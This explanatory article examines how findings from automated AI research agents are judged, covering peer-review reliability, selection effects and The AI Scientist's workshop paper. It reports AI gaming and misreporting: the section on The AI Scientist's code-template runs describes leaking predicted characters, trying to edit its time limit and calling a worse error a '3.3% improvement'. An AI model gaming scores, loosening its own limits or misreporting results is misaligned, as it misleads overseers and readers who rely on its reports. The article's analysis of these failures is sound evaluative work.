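# Language models as automated researchers: how the quality of their findings is defined and judged

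## What automated researchers do, and what makes a finding hard or publishable

An automated researcher, or research agent, is a large language model with tools that let it search the web, write and run code, and keep files. With these tools it can carry a research project through many steps with little or no human help. The model only produces text. The software and standing instructions around it, together called the scaffold, turn that text into actions and set the agent's budget and procedures. Since 2024, companies and universities have built many such systems, a large share of them for machine learning and mathematics, where a whole project can be done on a computer.

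An automated researcher takes over the whole research process, whereas earlier scientific software usually took over one step, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, tabulate who does each part of the work under five arrangements, from traditional research to full automation. Under full automation, AI does everything from the idea to the writing, and the table lists quality control as "AI (or none)" and accountability as "Unclear". Somebody still has to decide what such a system should look for and what would count as finding it.

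### The research loop

Automated research runs in a loop. The agent chooses a question, reads the literature, runs an experiment or attempts a proof, writes up the result, and then revises it in response to a review from people or from an automated reviewer (another language-model system that reads the paper and returns comments and a score). In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately thin scaffold around this loop, called ResearchArena. It gives the agent a field of computer science and a short guideline for each stage that "fixes the deliverable but not the research itself".

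Instructions can fix most things that someone could check without understanding the research, such as hours, spending, page count, and which files to keep. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave a coding agent about 7,300 words of instructions, including 12 hours to reach a first draft, a limit of 30 minutes per experiment, and a rule that the agent must save its plans before running the experiments that use them. But the agent still has to decide which of a dozen ideas to drop, how much data would make a negative result convincing, and whether a failed experiment means that the idea was wrong or only that the test was weak, because no instructions can settle these questions in advance. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to judge, before the work is done, which questions and approaches will prove worthwhile.

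Agents may not comply even with requirements that can be checked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked their agents to explore for a minimum amount of time before committing to an approach. One agent planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both papers from the main runs also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

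Even when people call a system autonomous, they usually choose the research area and select which outputs to report. Fujimura distinguishes these two decisions from a third, formulating a specific question within the area, and observes that humans made the first two in earlier demonstrations. The selection is easy to overlook. If an agent writes a hundred papers and a person shows only the best one, the result reflects both the agent's work and the person's selection, and readers who see only that paper cannot tell how often the agent does good work.

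### From a topic to an exact problem

Research directions run from very loose to very tight, and how tight a direction is determines what the agent can take credit for.

A topic is the loosest direction commonly given to an agent. ResearchArena's thirteen topics include "operating system design" and "causal learning", and the agent decides everything more specific. Even so, a topic gives the agent more direction than it seems to. In the first development run of his system, Fujimura named no field. The agent listed two candidates, picked an exact calculation for a variant of the classic puzzle about shared birthdays, and finished in about 12 minutes, though it had three hours.

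A question is narrower. It sets the subject of the answer but leaves the answer and the method open. One question Kirgis and colleagues used was how to design a detector for distribution shift (new data no longer resembling the old) in models built for tables of data. The agent had to work out which signals to look at and what evidence would show that a detector worked.

An agent given a hypothesis has to find out whether it is true or false. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) give the example "Gene VAV1 regulates IL2 production in immune tissue" in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*; IL2 is a signalling molecule of the immune system. Their system, POPPER, uses language-model agents to design and carry out tests of such claims.

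Some automated researchers are given a score to improve. In AutoResearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits one file of training code for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and looks for changes that lower the model's error on text held out from training. Problems like this are outcome-gradable, meaning that a fixed score measures success automatically. Anthropic has also set automated alignment researchers to work on improving a single score. This approach is attractive because nobody has to judge each result, but for the same reason, a change that improves only the score may go unnoticed.

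The most specific direction an automated researcher can be given is an exact problem statement. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten of these, taken from its authors' own unpublished mathematics. One concerns networks of points connected by links. It precisely defines an "ε-light" set of points, roughly one whose internal links make up only a small part of the network's structure. The task is to prove or disprove that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every network of n points contains an ε-light set of at least cεn points.

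A more specific direction makes success easier to recognise, but it also leaves much of the research to whoever wrote it. Abouzaid and colleagues argue that most of the important work in modern mathematics is "figuring out what the question actually is" and building a framework in which someone can answer it. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous statement about three-dimensional spaces. Before Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a dynamics that describes how they change. An agent that solves an exact problem has done the last stage of this kind of work. That can still be a great achievement, but it differs in kind from starting with a topic as broad as "causal learning" and finding something worth knowing.

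### What a review form asks

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Typically, three or four volunteer reviewers score each submission, and a more senior area chair recommends acceptance or rejection. On ICML's 2026 review form, reviewers rate a submission from 1 to 4 on each of four criteria, then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. NeurIPS uses nearly the same criteria under slightly different names.

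- *Soundness* (at NeurIPS, "quality") covers whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the methods suit the purpose, and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses.
- *Clarity* ("presentation" at ICML) is about whether an informed reader can follow the paper. At its best, an expert could reproduce the results from the text.
- *Significance* asks whether the problem matters and whether other people are likely to use the ideas or build on them.
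- *Originality* asks what is new and how it differs from earlier work. A new method is not necessary; a new insight into an old method also qualifies.

A paper can do well on some of these and badly on others. ICML tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact. A correct and rigorous paper may add very little, and an exciting idea is held to the same standard of rigour as any other. NeurIPS gives the example of a rigorous, clearly written proof that a linear classifier cannot separate two groups of data whose true boundary is curved. The result matters a lot, but it fails only on originality because readers already know it or would find it unsurprising.

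The form gives no rule for weighing the four against each other in the overall score. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, suspect that this causes some of the disagreement among reviewers, since one may care most about rigour and another about novelty. In their guidelines, neither conference asks reviewers to rerun experiments, and NeurIPS says that reviewers of theoretical papers should examine the core arguments but need not verify every line.

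### Four senses of "hard"

The review form has no field for difficulty, though people often have difficulty in mind when a result impresses them. The word can refer to at least four different properties.

A result can be hard in the sense of *costly to produce*, but cost alone is little indication of quality. The company Analemma reportedly spent $104,000 on its closed research system FARS, or roughly $1,040 per paper. Zhang and colleagues spent about $9 per paper in ResearchArena. They ran papers from both through the same automated reviewer. On its ten-point scale, the FARS papers averaged 5.06 and those of the best ResearchArena agent averaged 5.45. An automated reviewer is a questionable judge, but this comparison shows no sign that spending about a hundred times as much per paper produced better papers.

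A problem can be hard because it has remained unsolved despite serious attempts, as the Poincaré conjecture did for about a century. The ten First Proof questions require expertise but are not hard in this sense, because nobody outside the authors' circle had seen them and each already had a proof of roughly five pages or less. A problem may also be open simply because nobody has tried to solve it, in which case a reader can infer almost nothing about its difficulty from the word "open".

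A finding can be *unlikely to appear if the claim is false*, which is the statistical sense. POPPER enforces this by starting from the null hypothesis, for example that a gene does not regulate IL2. One agent proposes a test of something that should hold if the null hypothesis is true, and another runs the test and returns a p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme under the null hypothesis. POPPER converts each p-value p into an "e-value", e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the e-values together. It declares the claim validated only when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the user chose beforehand, so an error rate of 5% requires a product of at least 20. If the null hypothesis is true, the product has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the agent stops, so a false claim has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

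This procedure is strict because unsuccessful tests count. In a run on another gene, ZAP70, the first test returned a p-value of 1.0 and cut the running product to 0.5. The second returned 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. A third test produced no p-value, and the fourth, at 0.00047, took the product to 30.78. The 5% guarantee holds only if each thing tested really follows from the null hypothesis and the agent chooses the test without having looked at the data it will use. Huang and colleagues rely partly on a language model to judge whether the first condition is met, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that judgement.

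Finally, a result can be *difficult to check*. A human expert has to grade each First Proof answer, because it is a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and several different proofs may be correct. By contrast, the factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computing to find, but anyone can check them by multiplication. A proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step, is also easier to check than a prose proof, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Being difficult to check does not make a finding better, and it is a reason for more doubt until someone has checked the finding.

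In judging automated researchers, a *hard finding* is one that would be unlikely to appear if the claim it supports were false, and that others could not easily have obtained. A finding is not hard just because it is expensive or obscure.

### The best of twenty seeds

An impressive-looking result can fail this standard, as a simple example shows. A number called the random seed determines the random choices made in training a model, such as the order of the data, so the same code gives slightly different scores with different seeds. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. An agent tries a change that has no effect, runs it with 20 seeds, and reports the best score.

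The largest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 1.87 × 0.3, or about 0.56 points. So even if the new method has no real effect, the agent should expect to report a "gain" of about 0.56 points over the old method's average. A single run would beat that average by at least 0.4 points only about 9% of the time, but at least one of 20 runs would do so about 85% of the time.

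Now suppose the agent had averaged its 20 runs and compared them with the average of 20 runs of the old method. The standard error of that difference is 0.3 × √(2/20), about 0.095 points, and a gap of 0.4 is more than four times as large. Chance almost never produces that. The reported figure is the same 0.4 in both cases, and what separates them is the number of tries behind it and what the agent did with the rest. (The averaged gain might still be easy in the other respect, if anyone could have had it by training the model a little longer.)

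A reader may have no way to tell from the paper which case it is, because the evidence is in the code, logs and result files. An agent can produce a misleading result without intending to, if it is told to raise the score and allowed to retry. Raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking, and picking the lucky seed is one of its mildest forms. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that tries twenty datasets or twenty definitions of success.

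### Publishability and insight

Publishability is how likely a given venue's reviewers are to accept a paper. The same paper can be publishable at a workshop but have almost no chance at the main conference. Insight is what a result lets people explain, predict or do that they could not before.

Suppose a paper combines two known techniques, gains a real 0.4 points on a familiar benchmark, reports everything honestly and reads well. It could score respectably on every part of the review form without helping anyone understand the benchmark or the techniques better. The closest thing to systematic evidence on this comes from Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired NeurIPS in 2014 and followed up on the papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with later citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among 680 rejected papers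 they traced, the correlation was weak (0.22). They conclude that reviewers identified poor papers well but were bad at recognizing good ones.

That conclusion should be discounted somewhat, because selecting papers for high scores narrows the range of scores, which by itself pulls a correlation towards zero. Citations are also a rough measure of insight. Reviewers' stated confidence predicted citations better than their quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.25, and Cortes and Lawrence guess that this reflects how clearly the papers were written.

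Work can also be insightful without being publishable, and examples of this are better known. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that conferences should open a track for refutations and critiques, lists several. NeurIPS rejected knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, in 2014. ICLR rejected Adam, a method for adjusting a model during training, before reversing the decision in 2015. The most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted that year. Many of the First Proof questions are too small to publish alone, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, yet they come from steps that larger results depend on. NeurIPS also sets a high bar of significance and originality for papers whose main contribution is a negative result, so an agent may save other people months by showing that a plausible idea does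 not work and still have little to submit.

Human authors can tolerate the gap between acceptance and quality partly because most of them want more from a project than an acceptance. An agent told to produce an acceptable paper is aiming directly at acceptance, which is only a stand-in for quality. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

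### What an acceptance can show

NeurIPS tested the reliability of its peer review in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the 2021 one in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The intervals below are from Huang (2026), *The Review Lottery*.

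| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that went through both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| 95% confidence interval for the disagreement | 19.2–32.6% | 20.2–25.8% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

About half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run its review again. This is clearly better than choosing papers at random, and some of the disagreement is harmless. In 2021, area chairs marked many decisions as ones that could have gone either way, and counting these near misses as agreement reduces the disagreement to 16.0%. The committees agreed less on the more prestigious selections. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention, and only three papers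 were chosen by both.

Whether review has deteriorated since then depends on which scores are used. Huang finds no robust trend in estimated rerun disagreement at ICLR from 2017 to 2025, using scores recorded after reviewers had seen the authors' replies and each other's opinions. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) uses the scores reviewers gave before that discussion and finds that the signal in them weakens every year from 2023 to 2027. Both findings can be true, because discussion brings scores together whether or not it makes them more accurate. For ICLR 2027, with 40,458 papers under review, a simulated rerun with new reviewers accepts 47% of the accepted papers again, compared with 32% if papers were accepted at random.

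The same simulation shows roughly how much evidence one acceptance provides. A paper counts as good here if it is in the top 32% by the quality its reviewers would agree on over many readings. A random submission therefore has a 32% chance of being good before review. After an acceptance the chance is 58.5%, which multiplies the odds by about three. For a single paper, this is real but modest evidence, and it concerns only the judgments reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists would agree with each other and still be wrong.

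All of this assumes that the reader knows how many papers were submitted. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many machine-written papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. If each paper independently has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that 20 papers are all rejected is 0.9^20, or about 12%, which leaves an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Twenty papers cost about $180 at ResearchArena's price, and ICLR 2027 allowed each author 20 submissions.

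A much better system, whose papers each have a 30% chance of acceptance, is three times as likely as the weaker one to succeed on a single submission. But if each submits twenty papers, the better system has a 99.9% chance of at least one acceptance and the weaker one has 88%, so knowing that a system had a paper accepted barely helps to distinguish them. Papers from one system tend to share faults, so their outcomes are not fully independent and the 88% is probably somewhat too high, but the problem remains. It is the same problem as reporting the best of 20 runs, with reviewers in place of random seeds. Reporting the number of submissions largely fixes it, since two acceptances out of twenty look quite different from six. When an AI-written paper first passed peer review at a workshop, its developers disclosed that they had submitted three.

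## The AI Scientist: acceptance at a conference workshop

The AI Scientist produced the first wholly AI-written paper to pass peer review at a machine-learning workshop. Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, built the system with researchers at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first version, which modifies a small program written by people. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) replaced that program with an open-ended search in which the system writes its own code. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March 2026, described both approaches and a new automated reviewer.

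### Starting from a code template

The program that people supply, called a template, already trains a small model and plots the results. The 2024 team wrote three templates. The first trained diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, on simple two-dimensional shapes. The second trained a small language model on texts such as Shakespeare's plays. The third was for studying grokking, a sudden jump in a network's accuracy on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. A person also writes one or two sample ideas. The template fixes the model, the data and most of the measurements before the system proposes anything, so people direct the research much more closely than they would by supplying only a topic.

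The system then works through four steps.

1. It proposes ideas one after another, about fifty per run. The prompt casts the model as "an ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper" and shows it an archive of the ideas so far.
2. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, for up to ten rounds per idea and discards any idea that it judges too close to existing work.
3. Aider, a coding assistant that runs on a language model, edits the template and carries out up to five experiments, with up to four attempts to repair each one. The system takes notes after every experiment and plans the next.
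4. Aider fills in a blank conference paper section by section from those notes, and the system searches for papers to cite. An automated reviewer scores the result.

Each idea in the archive has a title, an experimental plan, and the model's scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. In the original design, the archive could also hold the reviewer's scores for finished papers, so that later ideas would build on what had worked. Lu and colleagues instead generated all the ideas without waiting for reviews, so they could run experiments in parallel. They saw no drop in average review scores, but no experimental result influenced which question came next. The system also often proposed very similar ideas in different runs.

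The scores that the model gives its own ideas are little help in ranking them either. In a sequence of grokking ideas that the team published, the first six that the model generated all scored 8 or 9 for interestingness. The team acknowledges that the model overestimates its ideas.

Runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the four language models tested, yielded 154 ideas across the three templates, including the human samples. The model classified 146 of them as novel, and 83 became complete papers. Average review scores ranged from 3.4 to 4.1 across the templates, compared with about 6 for an accepted NeurIPS paper. Papers cost roughly $10 to $15 each.

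In one of the better papers, the system proposed splitting a diffusion model into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail, and rated its own idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for novelty. It wrote working code, and its main table matched the experimental logs. But it reported a "3.3% improvement" on one dataset where the error had risen from 0.090 to 0.093, and it named graphics processors that were not used in the experiments. A mistake in the code also meant that the local branch never received the enlarged input the method called for. The automated reviewer only partly caught this mistake, by asking for more detail on the enlarging step. The method did improve results on some datasets, but Lu and colleagues suspect that the reason was not the one the paper gave.

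Other failures were closer to reward hacking. Some language-modelling ideas lowered the error by letting the model see characters it was supposed to predict. When experiments ran past the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the limit. The team advised readers to treat the papers as hints for further work and not to take their scientific content at face value.

### An outside test of the first version

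Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first version themselves for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They chose a field its developers had not tried, the energy use of recommender systems, and an undergraduate spent about 15 hours writing the template. The system added ten ideas to their two sample ideas and labelled all twelve novel. One of the ten was micro-batching, a well-known way of training on small portions of data. One of the two samples was a variant of cross-validation (a standard way of testing a model on different portions of the data), and the database the system searched already contained papers on it under exactly the same name. Beel and colleagues blame keyword matching for these errors. They also found that the scores for interestingness, novelty and feasibility had no apparent effect on what the system did afterwards.

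Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not repair. The developers had reported a similar failure rate. In their own runs, GPT-4o, the model Beel and colleagues also used, produced working experiments for 69 of the 136 ideas it had judged novel.

The more damaging part of the evaluation concerns the papers the system produced. Four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers, and the median paper cited five sources. One had the placeholder "Conclusions Here" instead of conclusions. The cross-validation experiment was supposed to compare four settings, but the system ran the same one each time and never reran the standard method. The resulting paper still presented the new method as more accurate, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible because the method, by design, can only save computation. Another paper claimed an energy saving because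 training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had risen.

This small test used one dataset and a deliberately simple template, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other fields. Beel and colleagues compare the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were still impressed that a complete paper cost about $6 and took about three and a half hours of human time.

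### Searching a tree of experiments

Version 2 came out two months later and changed several things criticised in the evaluation. Yamada and colleagues cite the evaluation without answering it point by point, but they removed the template and moved the literature search into idea generation, so the model can look for earlier work while forming an idea. The system now starts from a broad theme and writes something like a grant proposal. Its instructions are to pose a simple and elegant question and to write proposals that lead to papers "publishable at top ML conferences", so publishability is a criterion from the first step.

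The experiments form a tree. Each node is one attempt, with a plan, a script, results and plots. If the script crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it runs, a model that can read images examines the plots, and the system also marks the node as buggy if they are unclear or misleading. The system then picks several nodes to extend in parallel, repairing some of the buggy ones and refining the best of the others. A language model chooses the best nodes based on performance metrics, how training progressed and the plots.

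This search runs four times, once per stage. The first stage aims only for a working prototype and allows 21 nodes. The second tunes the training settings, the third runs the main experiments, and the fourth removes or changes one component at a time to see what each contributes. These three stages allow 12 nodes each. After every stage, the system carries the best node forward and reruns it with new random seeds to obtain an average and a standard deviation. The reruns largely correct for lucky seeds but do less to correct for selection among dozens of different scripts, since a script that happens to suit a particular test set will still suit it under a new seed.

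### The automated reviewer

The developers used another language model to grade the hundreds of papers the system writes. This reviewer reads only the paper and follows the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines. The 2024 prompt includes instructions to be critical and to give a bad score if the paper is bad "or you are unsure". The reviewer returns scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a decision. The system collects five such reviews of each paper, and the model then acts as area chair and combines them into one. In 2024, combining five reviews hardly changed the accuracy of the decisions, though it can make the scores vary less.

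The developers tested the reviewer by comparing its decisions with real ones at ICLR. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of ICLR's accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the percentage of its rejected papers that the reviewer rejects. Random guessing gives 50%. The human figure for comparison comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and measures how well one committee's decisions predict the other's.

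| | Balanced accuracy | Accepted papers it accepts | Rejected papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 48% | 83% |
| 2024 reviewer (GPT-4o), ICLR 2022 | 65% | 61% | 69% |
| 2026 reviewer (o4-mini), ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 83% | 55% |
| 2026 reviewer (o4-mini), ICLR 2025 | 66% | 83% | 48% |

The last row matters most because the underlying model cannot have seen the 2025 decisions in training. Lu and colleagues describe the reviewer as comparable to humans based on that evidence, but note that the comparison is inexact because the papers came from two different conferences.

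The balanced accuracy is the same, but the errors are almost exactly reversed. Human committees rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the 2026 automated reviewer accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. This matters a lot if the purpose is to certify that a paper is good. ICLR 2025 accepted 32% of its submissions. At the rates in the table, the automated reviewer would accept 62% of them, and 43% of those would be papers that ICLR also accepted. For a human committee with the NeurIPS error rates, that share would be 57%.

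The reviewer's strictness also depends on which model runs it and where the developers set the cutoff. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected. GPT-4o's own verdicts rejected 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, so the team ignored the verdicts and counted a score of 6 or more as an acceptance. This probably explains an odd result in the outside evaluation. Beel and colleagues gave the reviewer ten human-written papers, half of them accepted at their venues, and it accepted only one, which human reviewers had rejected.

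### Scores that rise with newer models

Lu and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, describe running The AI Scientist with a series of language models released between 2023 and 2025 and scoring the papers with the automated reviewer. Papers from newer models scored higher. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517), and the trend is very unlikely to be due to chance. Scores also rose when the tree search had more nodes. On average, papers from the most recent of these models came close to the reviewer's borderline score for a workshop. Sakana AI calls the trend a "scaling law" and expects later versions to be much more capable.

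Newer models write papers that o4-mini scores more highly. Some of that increase is probably real progress in research, since a better model writes code that crashes less often and finishes more of its experiments. But newer models also write more fluently and better anticipate reviewers' objections. Because o4-mini is given only the finished paper, both improvements raise the score whether or not the experiments are sounder.

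The judge's agreement with ICLR's decisions does not show whether the trend reflects better science, because the developers measured that agreement on papers written by people. People who write careful, well-organised papers have often been careful with their experiments too, so a judge can do reasonably well by rewarding signs of care. But a language model can write a paper that shows those signs even when the experiment does not work. To find out whether the science has improved, someone would have to check the code behind a sample of papers from each model, or have human experts judge the papers without knowing which model wrote them.

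The results were much worse with another automated reviewer, ScholarPeer, which also searches the literature. *ScientistOne* (2026), which introduces a competing system, used ScholarPeer to score papers from several systems, and it accepted none of the 15 papers by version 2 of The AI Scientist. The papers were on different tasks, so this does not contradict the trend, but it shows how much the absolute level of the ratings depends on the reviewer. For every system compared, clarity scored highest and soundness lowest.

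### Three submissions to a workshop

To have human reviewers judge the AI Scientist's work, its developers submitted papers it had generated to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites negative and unexpected results in deep learning. The conference and the workshop's organisers agreed to this, and a university ethics board approved it. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. All parties had agreed beforehand that the developers would withdraw any AI-written paper that was accepted, because the field had not yet decided whether to publish such work.

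Yamada and colleagues prompted the system with the workshop's theme and got about twenty ideas, then changed the prompt to favour practical applications and got about twenty more. They picked three of these ideas, ran each through the whole system several times with different seeds, and submitted the manuscript they judged best for each idea. Nobody edited the code, results or text.

Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. The comparison is partly fair, but a professor's choice is also part of the research. They say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, not how often it would.

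One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The organisers held no final discussion of the successful paper because they knew the team would withdraw it. Sakana AI acknowledges in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers could in theory still have rejected it. According to the *Nature* paper, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

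The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one would get in was 97%. Even if each had only a 30% chance, that figure would be 66%. The result therefore shows little more than that the system's papers are not hopeless by workshop standards. The developers also reviewed all three papers by the standards of the main conference and concluded that none was good enough.

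### The accepted paper

The successful paper, "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization", is about whether a network that has learned the parts of a problem can handle new combinations of them. The system trained an LSTM, a kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running internal state, to work out sums such as 3+4. It added a penalty to the training objective for large changes in that state:

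L = L_main + λ · (1/(T−1)) · Σ ‖h_(t+1) − h_t‖²

Here L_main is the ordinary prediction error, h_t is the state after symbol t, T is the length of the expression, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The hypothesis was that smoother changes would help the network build up an answer from its parts. The baseline reached about 84% accuracy on the test set. A larger λ reduced the changes, but accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell. The paper concludes that such a penalty may not be enough to make networks generalise to new combinations.

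The reviewers liked the clear account of an idea that had not worked, and asked for more explanation of why it should have worked. Yamada and colleagues then checked the code and found problems directly relevant to the conclusion.

The code applied the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the network combines them, instead of to the running state. In a sum like 3+4, this pushes the representations of "3" and "+" towards each other, which has little to do with how the network combines them. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 had praised the idea of "squeezing the hidden representations", which the experiment did not test.

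The test set also overlapped heavily with the training set. The paper describes it as 200 expressions "not seen during training", but when Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times, on average about 57% of the test set was also in the training set. The code they print suggests that even this figure is too low. Each expression combines two numbers from 1 to 9 with one of two operators, so only 162 expressions are possible. The chance that a given expression is missing from 1,000 random training examples is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%, so almost every test question would have appeared in training. The 57% probably comes from counting repeated expressions only once, since 200 random draws contain about 115 different expressions, or about 57% of 200.

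The system misread a more interesting result in the appendix. It had added attention, which lets a network draw directly on any earlier part of the sequence, and reported that this made no real difference. But in its own figure, the version with attention reached 100% accuracy, well above the baseline. When Yamada and colleagues reran both versions with numbers from 10 to 19, the one with attention scored 56% and the baseline scored 0%.

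A negative result is informative if the experiment would probably have shown an effect had there been one. This experiment could not have shown the effect claimed in the title, because it applied the penalty in the wrong place and tested the network on questions it had already seen. It shows that one way of pulling symbol representations together does not help a small network with single-digit arithmetic, and there was little reason to expect that it would. The finding is easy in that the same result would have appeared whether or not the hypothesis was true.

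The developers were more lenient, calling the paper technically sound and giving it 5 out of 10 for the workshop, a borderline accept, and 4 for the main conference. Sakana AI also defends the choice of venue by arguing that science needs somewhere to publish negative results. That is a good argument for such workshops, but negative results are also easier for an error-prone system to produce, because a faulty implementation usually leads to one, while a positive result requires something to work or appear to work.

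Similar errors appear in other automated research. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports four recurring failures in systems of this kind: leakage of test data into training, poorly chosen benchmarks, misused metrics, and selecting favourable results after the fact. One of the two submissions the workshop rejected, on how mislabelled training data affects a model's confidence, stated that a standard correction had helped only slightly, but the figure it cited did not show the correction.

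The people who chose the submissions either missed the problems in the accepted paper or did not treat them as disqualifying. According to Lu and colleagues, one of the team's three selection criteria was that the code correctly implemented the idea. Checking this properly is slow even for people who built the system, and a workshop reviewer with several papers to read has far less reason to attempt it.

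### Zochi at a main conference

In 2025, ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system built by another start-up, Intology. A main conference is a harder test than a workshop, so this acceptance is stronger evidence of the finished paper's quality. It is less clear how much of that quality came from the system, because *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that Intology's AI-generated papers involved some manual editing, whereas Sakana AI's submissions were its system's raw output. Correcting a few citations would hardly matter, but noticing and fixing a contradiction between a figure and the text would mean that a person had done some of the research.

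## Papers produced in order to be accepted

The AI Scientist's accepted paper rested on a faulty experiment. A paper can also mislead when its numbers are right, because a writer who already knows a result can invent a theory to fit it. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), finance professors at the University of Rochester and Penn State, used language models to do this 288 times, partly as a warning. Their system automates less than The AI Scientist does, because people chose the subject and designed every statistical test. The models only named the results and wrote about them, so it is easy to see what the writing adds to the evidence.

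### From 31,460 signals to 96

In this field, a signal is a number calculated from a company's accounts that might predict the later return on its shares. Novy-Marx and Velikov built 31,460 signals from Compustat, a database of company accounts, by combining accounting items and changes in those items. They had no theory about any particular combination. One signal divides a company's current assets by its earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization.

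They removed near-duplicates and signals with too little data, then put the rest through six tests in turn. The basic test sorts companies into groups by the signal and compares the returns of the highest and lowest groups. A signal passes only if the t-statistic of the difference (its size divided by its standard error) is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which happens by chance alone about 5% of the time.

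| Requirement, on top of those above it | Signals left |
|---|---|
| None | 31,460 |
| No near-duplicates | 29,315 |
| At least 30 companies at every date | 25,852 |
| Data up to December 2023 | 19,834 |
| At least 360 months of data | 17,074 |
| Significant with ten groups and equal weight for every company | 7,102 |
| Significant with five groups | 1,249 |
| Significant with group boundaries based on New York Stock Exchange companies | 808 |
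| Significant with companies weighted by market value | 640 |
| Significant after adjusting for six known factors in returns | 183 |
| Significant beside closely related published predictors | 96 |

If no signal had any real connection with returns, 30,000 tests at the 5% level would still yield about 1,500 false discoveries, and the 17,074 signals that reached the first test would yield about 854. In fact, 7,102 passed, more than eight times that number. Independent tests of worthless signals would almost never produce that many, but these signals share ingredients, so one accidental pattern can turn up in hundreds of them. Sorting companies into five groups instead of ten eliminated more than four-fifths of the 7,102.

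It is hard to say how many of the final 96 signals are false, because the six tests all use the same signal and largely the same returns. A worthless signal that passes one test by luck will probably pass the others too. If the tests were independent, a worthless signal would pass all six with probability 0.05⁶, and the expected number of false survivors would be about 0.0003. A single test would need a t-statistic of about 4.7 to keep the chance of any false positive among the 17,074 signals below 5%.

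Testing predictors on new data is a better check. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite work by Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, who compared predictors found by data mining with predictors from peer-reviewed papers. Both kinds lost about half their predictive power outside the data used to find them. In this field, then, a published theory and a referee's approval seem to add little to a predictor's reliability.

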